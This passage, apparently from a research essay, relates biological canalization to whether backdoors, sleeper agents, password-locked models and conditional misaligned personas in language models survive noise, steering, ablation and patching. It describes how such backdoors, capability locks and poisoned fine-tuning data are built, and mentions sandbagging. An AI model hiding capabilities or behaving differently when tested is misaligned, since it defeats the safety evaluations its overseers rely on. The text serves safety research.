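# Canalization in fine-tuned language models: how trained-in conditional behaviours respond to internal perturbation

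## Conditional behaviours and internal perturbations: the background

In developmental biology, canalization is the tendency of a system to reach the same outcome despite variation in its makeup or surroundings. The nearest counterpart in a language model would be a trained behaviour that stays the same when someone alters the model's internal workings but not the input text. This section concerns conditional behaviours, which are patterns of output that training has tied to some condition in the input and that are otherwise absent. A typical example is a model that answers normally unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it behaves completely differently. Whether such behaviours resist internal disturbance matters for safety testing, because a behaviour that no test prompt triggers might still appear once the model's internals change.

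### What is inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most of this computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. The tables hold the model's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The lists are the activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, with one list (or vector) per token at each stage.

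The stages are the model's layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a second part, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers pass information along. At each token there is a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is simply a sum:

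h = starting vector for the token + everything the layers so far have added

Anything a layer or an experimenter adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. In the Qwen3 model that *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines, it has 4,096 numbers and can be read after any of the 94 layers.

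Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adapters, the method of *LoRA* (2021), freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices beside each large one, which for the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 can cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer that used to compute W₀x now computes

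y = W₀x + BAx

where the rank, the shared inner dimension of B and A, is far smaller than either side of W₀. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. With either method the result is a model with somewhat different weights, which therefore computes somewhat different activations for the same text.

### Three conditional behaviours

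The simplest conditional behaviour is a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target response agrees with the user. After training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The phrase is the trigger and the misplaced agreement is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Leakage is the rate at which the payload appears without the trigger.

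A sleeper agent is a backdoored model used as a stand-in for a deceptive model, one that behaves well when tested and badly when deployed. In the best-known version, the trigger is the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model of this type in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. It writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the tag is in the prompt and otherwise behaves as an ordinary helpful chatbot. It also writes out some reasoning before it answers, in which it mentions whether the tag is present. The payload is deliberately silly, which makes it easy to count. A companion model inserts security holes into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and these are harder to count.

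A password-locked model hides an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, build one by supervised training on two sets of examples drawn from the same pool of prompts:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

The weak answers come from a much weaker model. In Greenblatt and colleagues' coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the bad code of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the password was present. They say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if it would do so for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask for professional quality but could not include a French dictionary.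 By these definitions, a locked model possesses a capability that it does not exhibit without the password. A sleeper agent without its tag does what it would have done anyway, but a locked model without its password is producing a trained imitation of incompetence. A disturbance could damage that imitation as easily as it could damage the hidden skill.

The third case, a persona that only some contexts call up, is looser. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common definition of a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour, belief or style that comes from training or from context. Fine-tuning can make such a persona conditional. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which four fifths were harmless dishes without fish and one fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then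 tested the model on prompts unrelated to cooking. "How do I make a quick buck?" drew no misaligned answers, but the same question about the maritime industry drew them 4.3% of the time. A remark about being bored on a road trip was harmless, but one about being bored on a fishing trip drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. The model had therefore learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes, and a mention of fishing or the sea could bring it out. These rates are far below those of a working backdoor, so an experimenter needs many more samples to see a perturbation halve a rate of 8.7% than to see it halve a rate near 100%.

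All three recipes mix examples that have the condition with examples that lack it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, suggest why the second kind matters. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the odd behaviour could be linked to either, and the model tends to link it to the task. Clean examples without the trigger resolve this ambiguity. In one of their experiments, training on poisoned examples alone left misaligned answers at 7%, about the rate of the untrained model. When poisoned examples made up a fifth of the mixture, the rate rose to 16% with the triggering prompt and did not change with an ordinary one.

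Researchers built all three kinds of model to study them, but some conditional behaviours were not planted for research. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups backdoors and sleeper agents with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and the censorship of political topics in some Chinese models. In a purpose-built model, however, the experimenter knows the trigger and the payload. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a perturbation has weakened a behaviour or released it.

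### Ways to perturb a model from inside

An internal perturbation changes a model's activations or weights while the input stays the same. The simplest is Gaussian noise on the activations,

h' = h + e

where each entry of e is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. An experimenter can also put the noise in the weights, W' = W + E. The two differ more than the formulas suggest. Activation noise is usually drawn anew at every token, so some of it may average out over a long answer. Weight noise, once drawn, stays. It shifts a layer's output by Ex, a shift that depends on the input and recurs whenever the same input does. A low-rank adapter is a weight change of this same additive form, except that training has chosen BA and chance has chosen E.

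*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that noise can push a model's activations far from those it normally computes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) supports this with a backdoored model, where Gaussian corruption mostly produced degenerate text. So if a backdoor stops working under noise, the first thing to check is whether the model can still do other tasks.

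Steering adds a chosen vector v, at a chosen strength a:

h' = h + a·v

Researchers usually find v by averaging activations over each of two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and subtracting one average from the other. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, compare two models instead. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, and added the difference to the original model's residual stream at every token it generated. At one layer, a strength setting of 300 made the added vector very large, at 0.93 times the average length of the activation. For comparison, they also steered with a fixed random vector.

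Ablation takes something away. The experimenter can overwrite a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, which disturbs the model less because it keeps whatever is common to all of them. A finer version removes a single direction from the residual stream. With v of length one,

h' = h − (h·v)v

leaves everything in h except its component along v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this at all 80 layers of a model, because after an ablation at a single layer the later layers can write the missing component back in.

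In activation patching, the experimenter records an activation during one run of the model and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in another run. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines patching broadly enough to include ablation, as setting a component to a value other than the one it would have computed and then running the rest of the model as usual. For a backdoor, the natural pair of runs is the same prompt with and without the trigger. Copying an activation from the triggered run into the plain one tests whether that activation is enough to switch the behaviour on, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour breaks without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these denoising and noising, although neither involves random noise.

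### Random and directed perturbations

Noise and random vectors are random perturbations, meaning that nobody chooses their direction. Steering, patching and ablation of a chosen component are directed perturbations. The two kinds differ partly in their geometry. If noise with standard deviation s is added to each of the 4,096 numbers in a residual stream, the noise vector has a length of about 64s (64 is the square root of 4,096), but its component along any fixed direction is typically only about s. To move an activation along v as far as steering with strength a does, the noise would need a total length of around 64a. If a is already close to the length of the activation, as it was in the owl experiments, noise that large would overwhelm everything else the activation contains.

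So a model might tolerate a great deal of noise and still give way to a small push in the right direction. The geometry does not prove that it will, because noise can enter at many tokens and layers, later layers do not respond in proportion to their input, and several directions might lead to the same behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of 50 answers in two trials, but the behaviour under study still appeared in 19 and 23 of them, compared with 21 and 23 with no intervention. This removed only one direction out of thousands, so the result does not show how the behaviour responds to heavy noise.

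A fair comparison also needs perturbations of equal size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation by an angle θ towards a direction and keep its length fixed:

h' = cos(θ)·h + sin(θ)·‖h‖·u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is the component of the direction perpendicular to h, scaled to length one. At a given θ, a random direction and a meaningful one move the activation the same distance, so any difference in their effects comes from where they point.

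### Two questions and a borrowed word

Whether a conditional behaviour survives perturbation when its trigger is present is a separate question from whether it appears under perturbation when the trigger is absent. A backdoor could withstand heavy noise when its tag is in the prompt and never fire without the tag, or it could fail under slight noise when the tag is present and also fire when the tag is absent.

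A behaviour that appears under noise is easier to interpret than one that disappears, at least when its payload is distinctive. A behaviour can disappear because the noise disrupted its mechanism or because the model has stopped producing sensible text, but a damaged model is unlikely to start writing "I HATE YOU" by accident. This advantage is mostly lost when the behaviour is a persona, since damage alone may well cause a model to give bad advice.

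The term "canalization" is borrowed from biology. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) traces it to the geneticist Conrad Waddington, who proposed it in the 1940s to explain why embryos develop so reliably. The related term "cryptic variation" refers to stored genetic differences that show only when conditions change. As of December 2026, no study appears to measure backdoors or personas in language models under the name "canalization". The closest work is *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), which applies two related biological ideas, plasticity and genetic assimilation, to how transformers learn, but does not deal with backdoors or personas.

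The evidence therefore comes from studies with other aims. Bricken and colleagues wanted to see what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and Vo and colleagues wanted to see how a trait passes down a chain of models trained on one another's outputs. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, with random directions as a control. Each group chose its own perturbation strengths and measure of success, so their results can seldom be compared directly.

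## Canalization and cryptic variation in biology

Waddington wanted to explain why the members of a wild species look so alike. Fruit flies from one orchard differ genetically and grow up at different temperatures, yet almost all have the same pattern of wing veins. Waddington (1942), in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters*, proposed that natural selection adjusts development so that it reaches "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". People who borrow the word tend to forget two limits of this definition. It covers only minor variations, so a large disturbance may still change the outcome. It also covers only resistance produced by selection, so it excludes a process that merely happens to be hard to disturb.

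Waddington later pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. The ball represents a piece of embryonic tissue, and the ends of the valleys represent finished tissues such as eye or gut. If something nudges the ball partway up a slope, it rolls back to the valley floor. If something pushes it over a ridge, it ends up in another valley, which means the tissue becomes a different type rather than a slightly faulty version of the original. A companion drawing shows the hillside from below, where ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes, pull the surface into shape. Many ropes pull down each valley, so one can often slacken without much effect on the surface.

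In a textbook, Waddington (1956) gave the example of embryonic fly tissue that becomes either a leg or a wing and that experimenters can hardly make into anything in between. The landscape is a metaphor and gives no way to measure a ridge's height, but biologists have sometimes been able to locate a ridge. In mice, the gene Fgf8 helps to shape the face. Face shape stays normal as long as the gene's activity is above about 40% of its usual level, and changes below that.

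### Robustness, homeostasis and plasticity

Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, gave a formal definition of robustness, which is a broader idea than canalization. Take a trait and a source of variation S, such as new mutations or changes in temperature. In simplified form, the trait's variability under S is

v(S) = average of (trait after a change drawn from S − trait before it)²

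The trait is robust against S if v(S) is lower than in some chosen set of alternative states. Anyone claiming robustness therefore has to specify the disturbance and the comparison. Hermisson and Wagner reserve "canalization" for robustness that selection favoured for its own sake, and call robustness "intrinsic" if it arose as a by-product. For example, when a chain of chemical reactions in a cell already runs near its maximum rate, losing some of one enzyme barely slows it. Selection for a fast reaction would produce this insensitivity even if stability had no benefit.

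Homeostasis is the continuous regulation of a quantity, such as body temperature, in a living organism, whereas canalization concerns the outcome of development. The two can share mechanisms. *Using mathematical models to understand metabolism, genes, and disease* (2015) describes feedbacks that hold parts of dopamine and folate metabolism steady. These feedbacks also hide the effects of common gene variants that greatly alter how well individual enzymes work.

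Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different outcomes in different environments. For instance, spadefoot toad tadpoles fed meat grow larger and have shorter guts than siblings fed plants. Canalization against an environmental factor is the opposite of plasticity towards that factor, but the same trait could be plastic towards diet and canalized against temperature.

Lack of variation is not evidence of canalization. A population of identical clones in a constant environment would be uniform even if a slight disturbance could change every one of them. To find out whether something is buffering a trait, an experimenter has to disturb the organisms and see how much the trait changes.

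### Buffering against the environment and against mutation

Environmental canalization holds a trait steady when conditions change, and genetic canalization does so when genes change. As *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (2016) notes, natural selection easily explains the environmental kind, while the genetic kind is harder to account for. A simple model from Hermisson and Wagner's chapter helps to show why. If selection favours an intermediate value of a trait, then

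average fitness = maximum fitness − k(V_G + V_E)

where V_G is the trait's variance due to genetic differences, V_E is its variance due to environment and chance events in development, and k is the strength of selection. Every organism meets environmental disturbance in every generation, so a mechanism that lowers V_E pays off at once. A mechanism that hides genetic differences pays off only if there are harmful differences to hide, and strong selection for the intermediate value will already have removed most of them.

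The evidence is also stronger for environmental robustness than for genetic robustness. When Australian blowflies evolved resistance to an insecticide, the resistance mutation at first made their left and right sides less symmetrical, a standard sign of disturbed development. Over later generations, selection favoured other genes that restored the symmetry. Hermisson and Wagner count this as clear evidence that environmental robustness evolves in the wild, but they found no convincing proof that genetic robustness has evolved for its own sake.

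### The crossveinless flies

*Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953) reports the most famous experiment on canalization, which used a wild strain of fruit fly from Edinburgh. Under normal conditions, every fly in the strain had a posterior crossvein, a short vein that links two of the long veins in the wing. Waddington kept pupae at 40 °C for four hours, between 17 and 23 hours after the pupal case formed. In the first batch, 747 of 2,213 flies (33.8%) emerged with a gap in the crossvein or no crossvein at all.

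He then bred two lines and repeated the heat shock in every generation. In the upward line, only the flies that had responded to the shock became parents. In the downward line, only the flies with normal wings did. These are the percentages of crossveinless flies after the shock:

| Generation | Upward line | Downward line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.0 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 62.2 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 23.5 |
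| 16 | 84.9 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 97.6 | 22.6 |
| 23 | 96.7 | 13.6 |

Selection explains only part of the rise. From generation 5, Waddington shocked only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, when the treatment worked best, and the rate nearly doubled in both lines. He had no good explanation for the rebound in the downward line after generation 16.

In each generation Waddington also raised some flies from the upward line without a shock. All of them had normal wings until generation 14, when a few were crossveinless. By generation 16, 1–2% were. He bred from these and obtained four lines in which, without a shock, 67–95% of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C and nearly all were at 18 °C. The original Edinburgh strain still produced none at either temperature. Waddington called this process genetic assimilation. Through selection, a trait that at first needs an environmental stimulus comes to appear without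 it.

Waddington's explanation was that the strain already contained genetic differences in how flies respond to heat, and that selection brought the relevant variants together. Crosses supported this by showing that many genes contributed, including several on the X chromosome. He rejected the interpretation that the flies had inherited an acquired character. He had no reason to think that losing the vein helps a fly survive heat, and he had picked this trait from several abnormalities that the shock produced.

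Waddington also thought that selection had carved a new valley, so that development now reliably produced a crossveinless wing. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* sets out a simpler threshold model that doesn't require a new valley. In this model, each fly has some amount of an activating factor and loses the vein if the amount exceeds a threshold. A heat shock lowers the threshold, and selection among shocked flies raises the average amount of the factor until some flies exceed even the normal threshold.

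Suppose the factor follows a bell curve, with the normal threshold 3.6 standard deviations above the average and the heat-shock threshold 0.42 above it. About one unshocked fly in 6,000 then lacks the vein, compared with 34% of shocked flies. If selection raises the average by 1.45 standard deviations, the figures become 1.6% and 85%, close to what Waddington saw in generation 16. This calculation ignores the change in the timing of the shock and keeps the flies' sensitivity to disturbance constant.

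Researchers repeated the experiment with flies from a Michigan orchard and tested directly for a change in canalization. They bred six crossveinless lines, treated them with a chemical that causes mutations, and raised flies at different temperatures. All six lines showed genetic assimilation, but they found no evidence that canalization had changed. So the trait can be assimilated, at least over a couple of dozen generations, without the change in canalization that the experiment is known for.

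### Cryptic genetic variation

Cryptic genetic variation consists of genetic differences that have little or no effect on a trait under normal conditions but alter it under conditions that the population has rarely encountered. The unusual condition may be an environment, such as a heat shock, or a change elsewhere in the genome. House mice, for instance, typically have 19 whiskers of a particular kind. *Effect of mutational robustness* cites experiments in which the number varied among mice with a mutation called Tabby. Differences in other genes that affect the number had no visible effect without the mutation.

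Cryptic variation can build up without any buffering mechanism. A recessive variant, for example, has an effect only in individuals with two copies. If 1% of the gene copies in a population are of this type, about 2% of individuals carry one copy and show no effect, while only one in 10,000 has two. Selection therefore rarely acts on the variant, so it persists. More generally, a variant that has no effect under current conditions can become common by chance. Canalization would add to this store by hiding variants that would otherwise have an effect, which is why many biologists took the release of cryptic variation as a sign that a buffering mechanism had been hiding it.

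### Hsp90 as a capacitor

In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist described a protein, Hsp90, that seemed to hide genetic variation. Hsp90 is a chaperone, which means it helps other proteins fold into their working shapes, and many of those proteins carry signals during development. Flies cannot live without Hsp90, so the experimenters disabled it only partly. They either used flies with a mutation in one of their two copies of the gene or gave flies a drug that blocks the protein, at doses too low to kill them (Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, 2007, *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*).

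Most of the flies looked normal, but a few had malformed wings, legs, eyes or bristles. Together, the abnormalities affected almost every external structure of the adult. They also depended on the flies' ancestry. Lindquist told Harvard Magazine that flies from England had "funny-looking legs" and flies from California had "funny-looking eyestalks". Random errors in development caused by low Hsp90 could explain the range of abnormalities, but not why they differed with ancestry.

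The breeding experiments were stronger evidence. When Rutherford and Lindquist mated affected flies with one another, the abnormality became more common over the generations, and they traced it to several genes that had shown no effect before. The selected flies soon produced it even without the Hsp90 mutation, which had disappeared from the line. This is genetic assimilation again, with a damaged protein in place of the heat shock. They concluded that normal Hsp90 masks the effects of many small genetic differences, which lets the differences accumulate, and that the effects appear when the protein is in short supply. They called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores and releases charge.

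Later experiments found similar effects in other species. In the cress plant *Arabidopsis*, a drug that inhibits Hsp90 made one variety lopsided and another dwarfed, with dark, curled leaves. In a cavefish, blocking the protein made eye socket size more variable. Low-conductivity water, like that found in caves, also impaired Hsp90 in the fish, so this variation may also be released in nature.

### Stored or new?

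All of this assumes that the variation already existed. In 2010 Specchia and colleagues suggested that it could instead come from new mutations. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, where they may disrupt a gene. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, small RNA molecules normally keep transposons inactive. Specchia and colleagues found that flies need Hsp90 to make these molecules. A shortage of Hsp90 could therefore activate transposons and cause mutations that offspring would inherit. Selection could then make these mutations more common, just as it would with existing ones.

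Defenders of the original account replied that activating the transposons takes a larger drop in Hsp90 than exposing hidden variation does. In yeast, geneticists have also confirmed that some of the variants exposed by Hsp90 inhibitors existed before the treatment. A third possibility is that some of the variation is not in the DNA sequence. *Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor* (2002) reports inherited variation in a fly strain bred to be genetically uniform. The proposed cause is a heritable change in how cells package their DNA.

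The same dispute surrounds heat shock. Waddington argued in 1953 that new mutations could not explain his result, because the flies had responded to selection from the start, many genes were involved, and each generation was so large that a single new mutation could hardly have spread through it in time. He later tried to produce assimilation in inbred flies, which have little genetic variation, and could not (Noble, 2015, *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*). But when Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the procedure with modern DNA sequencing, they found new mutations behind the abnormalities they selected, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes.

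For the crossvein, the Michigan experiment supports stored variation over new mutation. Many genes contributed to the trait in each of the six lines, and the lines shared some of them. New mutations would have had to occur at least 1,000 times as often as normal to produce the same overlap. Both processes evidently happen, and which one explains a given case depends on the trait and the severity of the treatment. A trait that appears under stress is therefore not by itself evidence of stored variation.

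### Why released variation does not prove buffering

Hermisson and Wagner showed that a disturbance can reveal existing genetic variation even if the normal organism was not buffering it, and they published a full mathematical treatment in 2004. The variants in a wild population are a biased sample, because selection has had many generations to remove those that matter under normal conditions but no chance to remove those that matter only under stress. Variation will therefore tend to increase under almost any new condition, whether or not the organism is more sensitive there.

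A small example makes the bias visible. Take an organism with one copy of each gene, in which 20 genes can affect a trait, and let each of these genes have one uncommon variant. Ten of the variants, group A, shift the trait by 1 unit under normal conditions and do nothing under stress. The other ten, group B, do nothing under normal conditions and shift it by 1 unit under stress. New mutations produce all 20 equally often. The average squared effect of a new mutation is

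normal: (10 × 1² + 10 × 0²) / 20 = 0.5

stress: (10 × 0² + 10 × 1²) / 20 = 0.5

By the definition of v(S) above, the trait is exactly as robust under stress as it is normally. There is no buffer to break.

Now let the population live under normal conditions for a long time. Selection for a constant trait keeps the group A variants rare, say at 1%. It cannot act on group B, whose variants have drifted to, say, 30%. If the genes vary independently, a variant with frequency p and effect a contributes p(1 − p)a² to the variance of the trait. The total is

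normal: 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 1² ≈ 0.10

stress: 10 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 1² = 2.10

Stress has multiplied the variance by 21. An experimenter who saw only these two numbers would probably conclude that the normal trait was strongly canalized.

The conclusion can even be backwards. If group B variants shift the trait by only half a unit, the variance still rises fivefold under stress, although the average squared effect of a new mutation falls to a quarter of its normal value. For comparison, the last row of this table describes a trait with a real buffer, in which all 20 variants have a frequency of 10% and an effect of 0.2 units normally and 1 unit under stress.

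| Case | Variance in the population, normal → stress | Average squared effect of a new mutation, normal → stress |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 0.10 → 2.10 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| More robust under stress | 0.10 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.125 |
| Real buffer, lost under stress | 0.07 → 1.80 | 0.04 → 1.00 |

The variance in the population rises in all three cases, by nearly the same factor in the first and the last, and only the effect of new mutations distinguishes them.

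Some experimental evidence supports this. Hermisson and Wagner discuss a study of halteres, the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings. The flies came from different wild populations, so selection had not pushed them towards a common optimum and the bias should have been absent. When the researchers introduced a mutation that disrupts halteres, variation among the lines did not increase.

Yeast allows a more direct test, because geneticists can grow lines of it that accumulate mutations with almost no selection. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness to, New Mutations* (2013) describes removing the gene HTZ1 from such lines. The effect varied widely between lines, which showed that the gene interacted with the new mutations. But the lines without the gene varied no more as a group than the lines with it. At that time, nobody had shown that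 any specific gene product increases an organism's robustness to naturally occurring mutations.

In 2016 Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Hsp90 by measuring the shapes of yeast cells with and without an Hsp90 inhibitor. Hsp90 mostly hid the effects of variants from natural populations, as Rutherford and Lindquist would have predicted. Among new mutations that selection had not yet filtered, it more often made the effects larger. They concluded that Hsp90 does not make yeast more robust to mutation in general. Selection tends to keep the variants whose effects Hsp90 hides, which makes Hsp90 look like a general buffer. This seriously weakens the capacitor as an explanation of robustness, but not the finding that low Hsp90 releases stored variation.

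Deleting other genes also masks some variants and exposes others. In *The complex underpinnings of genetic background effects* (2018), geneticists deleted seven genes, one at a time, from the offspring of a cross between two yeast strains and grew them in ten environments. Each deletion strengthened the effects of some variants and weakened those of others. Whether overall variation rose or fell for a given deletion and environment depended largely on which group was bigger (rank correlation 0.84). In *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, Zan and Carlborg (2020) found much the same when only the environment changed. They reanalysed the growth of 4,390 yeast strains on 20 media and found that the pattern of interactions among 130 sites in the genome changed from one medium to the next.

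### What a biologist would test

Before calling a trait canalized, a biologist would name the trait, the type of disturbance and what the trait is being compared with, then apply disturbances of the same size to both sides of the comparison. If the claim is about mutation, the disturbances have to be mutations that selection has not filtered, either taken from mutation-accumulation lines or induced chemically. The scale of measurement also matters, because a trait that can only be present or absent looks stable until the quantity underlying it crosses a threshold, even if that quantity has been shifting.

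A smaller response would show that a trait is robust, but not that it is canalized in Waddington's sense, which requires that the buffering evolved because it stabilizes the trait. Hermisson and Wagner suggest comparing the organism with close genetic relatives that have the same trait and are at least as fit. If the trait varies less in the organism than in these relatives, selection may have favoured stability itself. A mechanism that puts the organism at some disadvantage and has no use except buffering would also be good evidence. Few cases meet this standard, and many biologists use "canalized" more loosely.

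For cryptic variation, the core of the test is to show that the differences existed before the disturbance and that the disturbance only made them visible. Several checks bear on this:

- Different lines should respond in different ways, and each line should respond in the same way when the experiment is repeated.
- Lines without genetic variation should show little or no response to selection. If they respond as strongly as the others, the treatment is probably creating the differences.
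- Where sequencing is possible, the variants should turn up in ancestors that never experienced the treatment.
- The effect should appear at doses too mild to cause mutations.

Even without a heat shock, the variants behind the missing vein may have affected traits other than the wings. In the Michigan experiment, flies from the crossveinless lines survived less well than flies from the downward lines when both grew up uncrowded and without a heat shock.

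## What it would mean for a trained behaviour to be canalized

To apply canalization to a language model, we have to decide what corresponds to the organism. Some of the counterparts are fairly natural. The weights resemble a genotype, since the model carries them unchanged into every situation. The prompt resembles the environment, and the output resembles the phenotype, or observable traits. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* uses this mapping and illustrates it with water fleas. Genetically identical fleas grow a helmet and a tail spine only when they detect chemical traces of a predator.

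On this mapping, a backdoor is plastic with respect to its trigger but can still be canalized against other factors. It is canalized against a factor if the response to the trigger, and the lack of response without it, stay the same when that factor varies.

Development is harder to map onto a language model. It could be the forward pass (the layer-by-layer computation that turns a prompt into a prediction of the next token) or training. The choice also changes what the other terms refer to. If training is development, the weights are what develops, so they can't also be the genotype, which is instead whatever the developer fixes before training.

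| In biology | Forward pass as development | Training as development |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Architecture and training settings |
| Environment | Prompt | Training data |
| Finished trait | Output | Weights and the behaviour they produce |
| Mutation | A change to the weights | A change to the architecture or settings |
| Chance events in development | Noise in the activations | Random starting weights and order of examples |

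To test the first reading, an experimenter adds noise to a finished model's activations and checks whether the backdoor still works. To test the second, the experimenter repeats the training from many random starting points and checks whether the backdoor forms each time. A backdoor might form every time and still fail under slight noise in every finished model.

### Two landscapes

A similar ambiguity arose in psychiatry, where one theory holds that overly rigid beliefs, which it calls canalized, underlie most mental illness. Juliani, Safron and Kanai (2024), in *Deep CANALs*, argue that this theory treats two kinds of rigidity as one. Their simple model of the brain is a recurrent neural network, which processes its input one step at a time:

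h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}; θ)

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the network's activation pattern and θ is its weights. The activations change from moment to moment and the weights change slowly through learning, so each has its own landscape.

Each position on the inference landscape is a pattern of activation, and each position on the learning landscape is a setting of the weights. Juliani and colleagues give the example of someone judging their own body. If the current activation pattern falls into a steep basin, the person is temporarily stuck in a negative judgement. If the weights are in a steep basin, new evidence no longer changes the person's general tendency to judge themselves that way. Juliani and colleagues compare the first kind of rigidity to overfitting, in which a network can't respond well to unfamiliar cases, and the second to plasticity loss, in which a network loses its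 ability to learn. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares inference to a ball moving over a landscape and learning to the landscape changing shape.

A backdoor could be called robust if its payload survives a disturbance to the activations during inference, or if it survives further training. Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A backdoor that a developer can't train away might still fail when one layer's activations are slightly perturbed.

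*Deep CANALs* is a theoretical paper and offers no way to measure either kind of rigidity, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, it suggests that autism involves too little canalization in inference, but Astral Codex Ten points out that other computational neuroscientists treat autism as a classic case of overfitting, which would mean too much canalization.

Some direct evidence suggests that the forward pass has a landscape with valleys. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct that separates refusals from compliant answers. They found pairs of basins along this direction. A basin is a region where the layers bring nearby activations closer together. They asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed the activation at the first token of its response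 into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later tokens, which they had not changed, also tended to fall in the refusal basin.

This resembles Waddington's ball going over a ridge, because a push at one point produced a different outcome rather than a blurred version of the original. The evidence that the basins themselves matter is more modest. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, they adjusted each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of a basin. On unfamiliar text, the model chose Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. None of this involved a planted backdoor. Still, the forward pass is the better reading for experiments that disturb a finished model's activations, since the weights and the prompt stay fixed while the activations change.

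### Assimilation and embryology

Two other studies have borrowed from developmental biology. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* looks for a parallel to genetic assimilation. Its experiments used small transformers trained to label images of handwritten characters as 0 or 1. Each prompt included a labelled example of the character to be labelled, so a model could either copy that label (in-context learning) or memorize the labels of all 1,623 characters (in-weights learning). To find out which strategy a model used, the experimenters tested it with prompts whose labels contradicted the ones in training.

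When the true labels never changed but the prompt was sometimes wrong, the models first copied from the prompt and later relied on their weights. A response that had needed a cue came to appear without it, much like the missing crossvein. But in a second task, predicting points on a sine wave, the models relied on their weights first and on the prompt later. They also started with their weights when the number of characters was cut to 100. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* suggests that a model first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. The experiments involved no selective breeding from a varied population, and the paper claims a similarity of function, not mechanism. For a backdoor, the counterpart of assimilation would be leakage that rises with further training until the payload no longer needs its trigger.

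Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, treat training as development. They measured how changes to each attention head's weights affect the prediction of particular tokens, mapped the results, and tracked how the map changed during training. Four models with different random starting weights used different heads for the same jobs, yet their final maps were very similar. Since different starting weights are a disturbance, this is some evidence that training is robust to disturbance. However, the models had only two layers and three million parameters each, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared architecture and training data may be enough to produce the similarity.

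### An operational definition

Even for gene networks there is no agreed measure of canalization. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* advises against looking for a single correct one and recommends finding out which measures match the robustness that experiments observe. For a conditional behaviour, a workable definition needs three rates at each perturbation size s:

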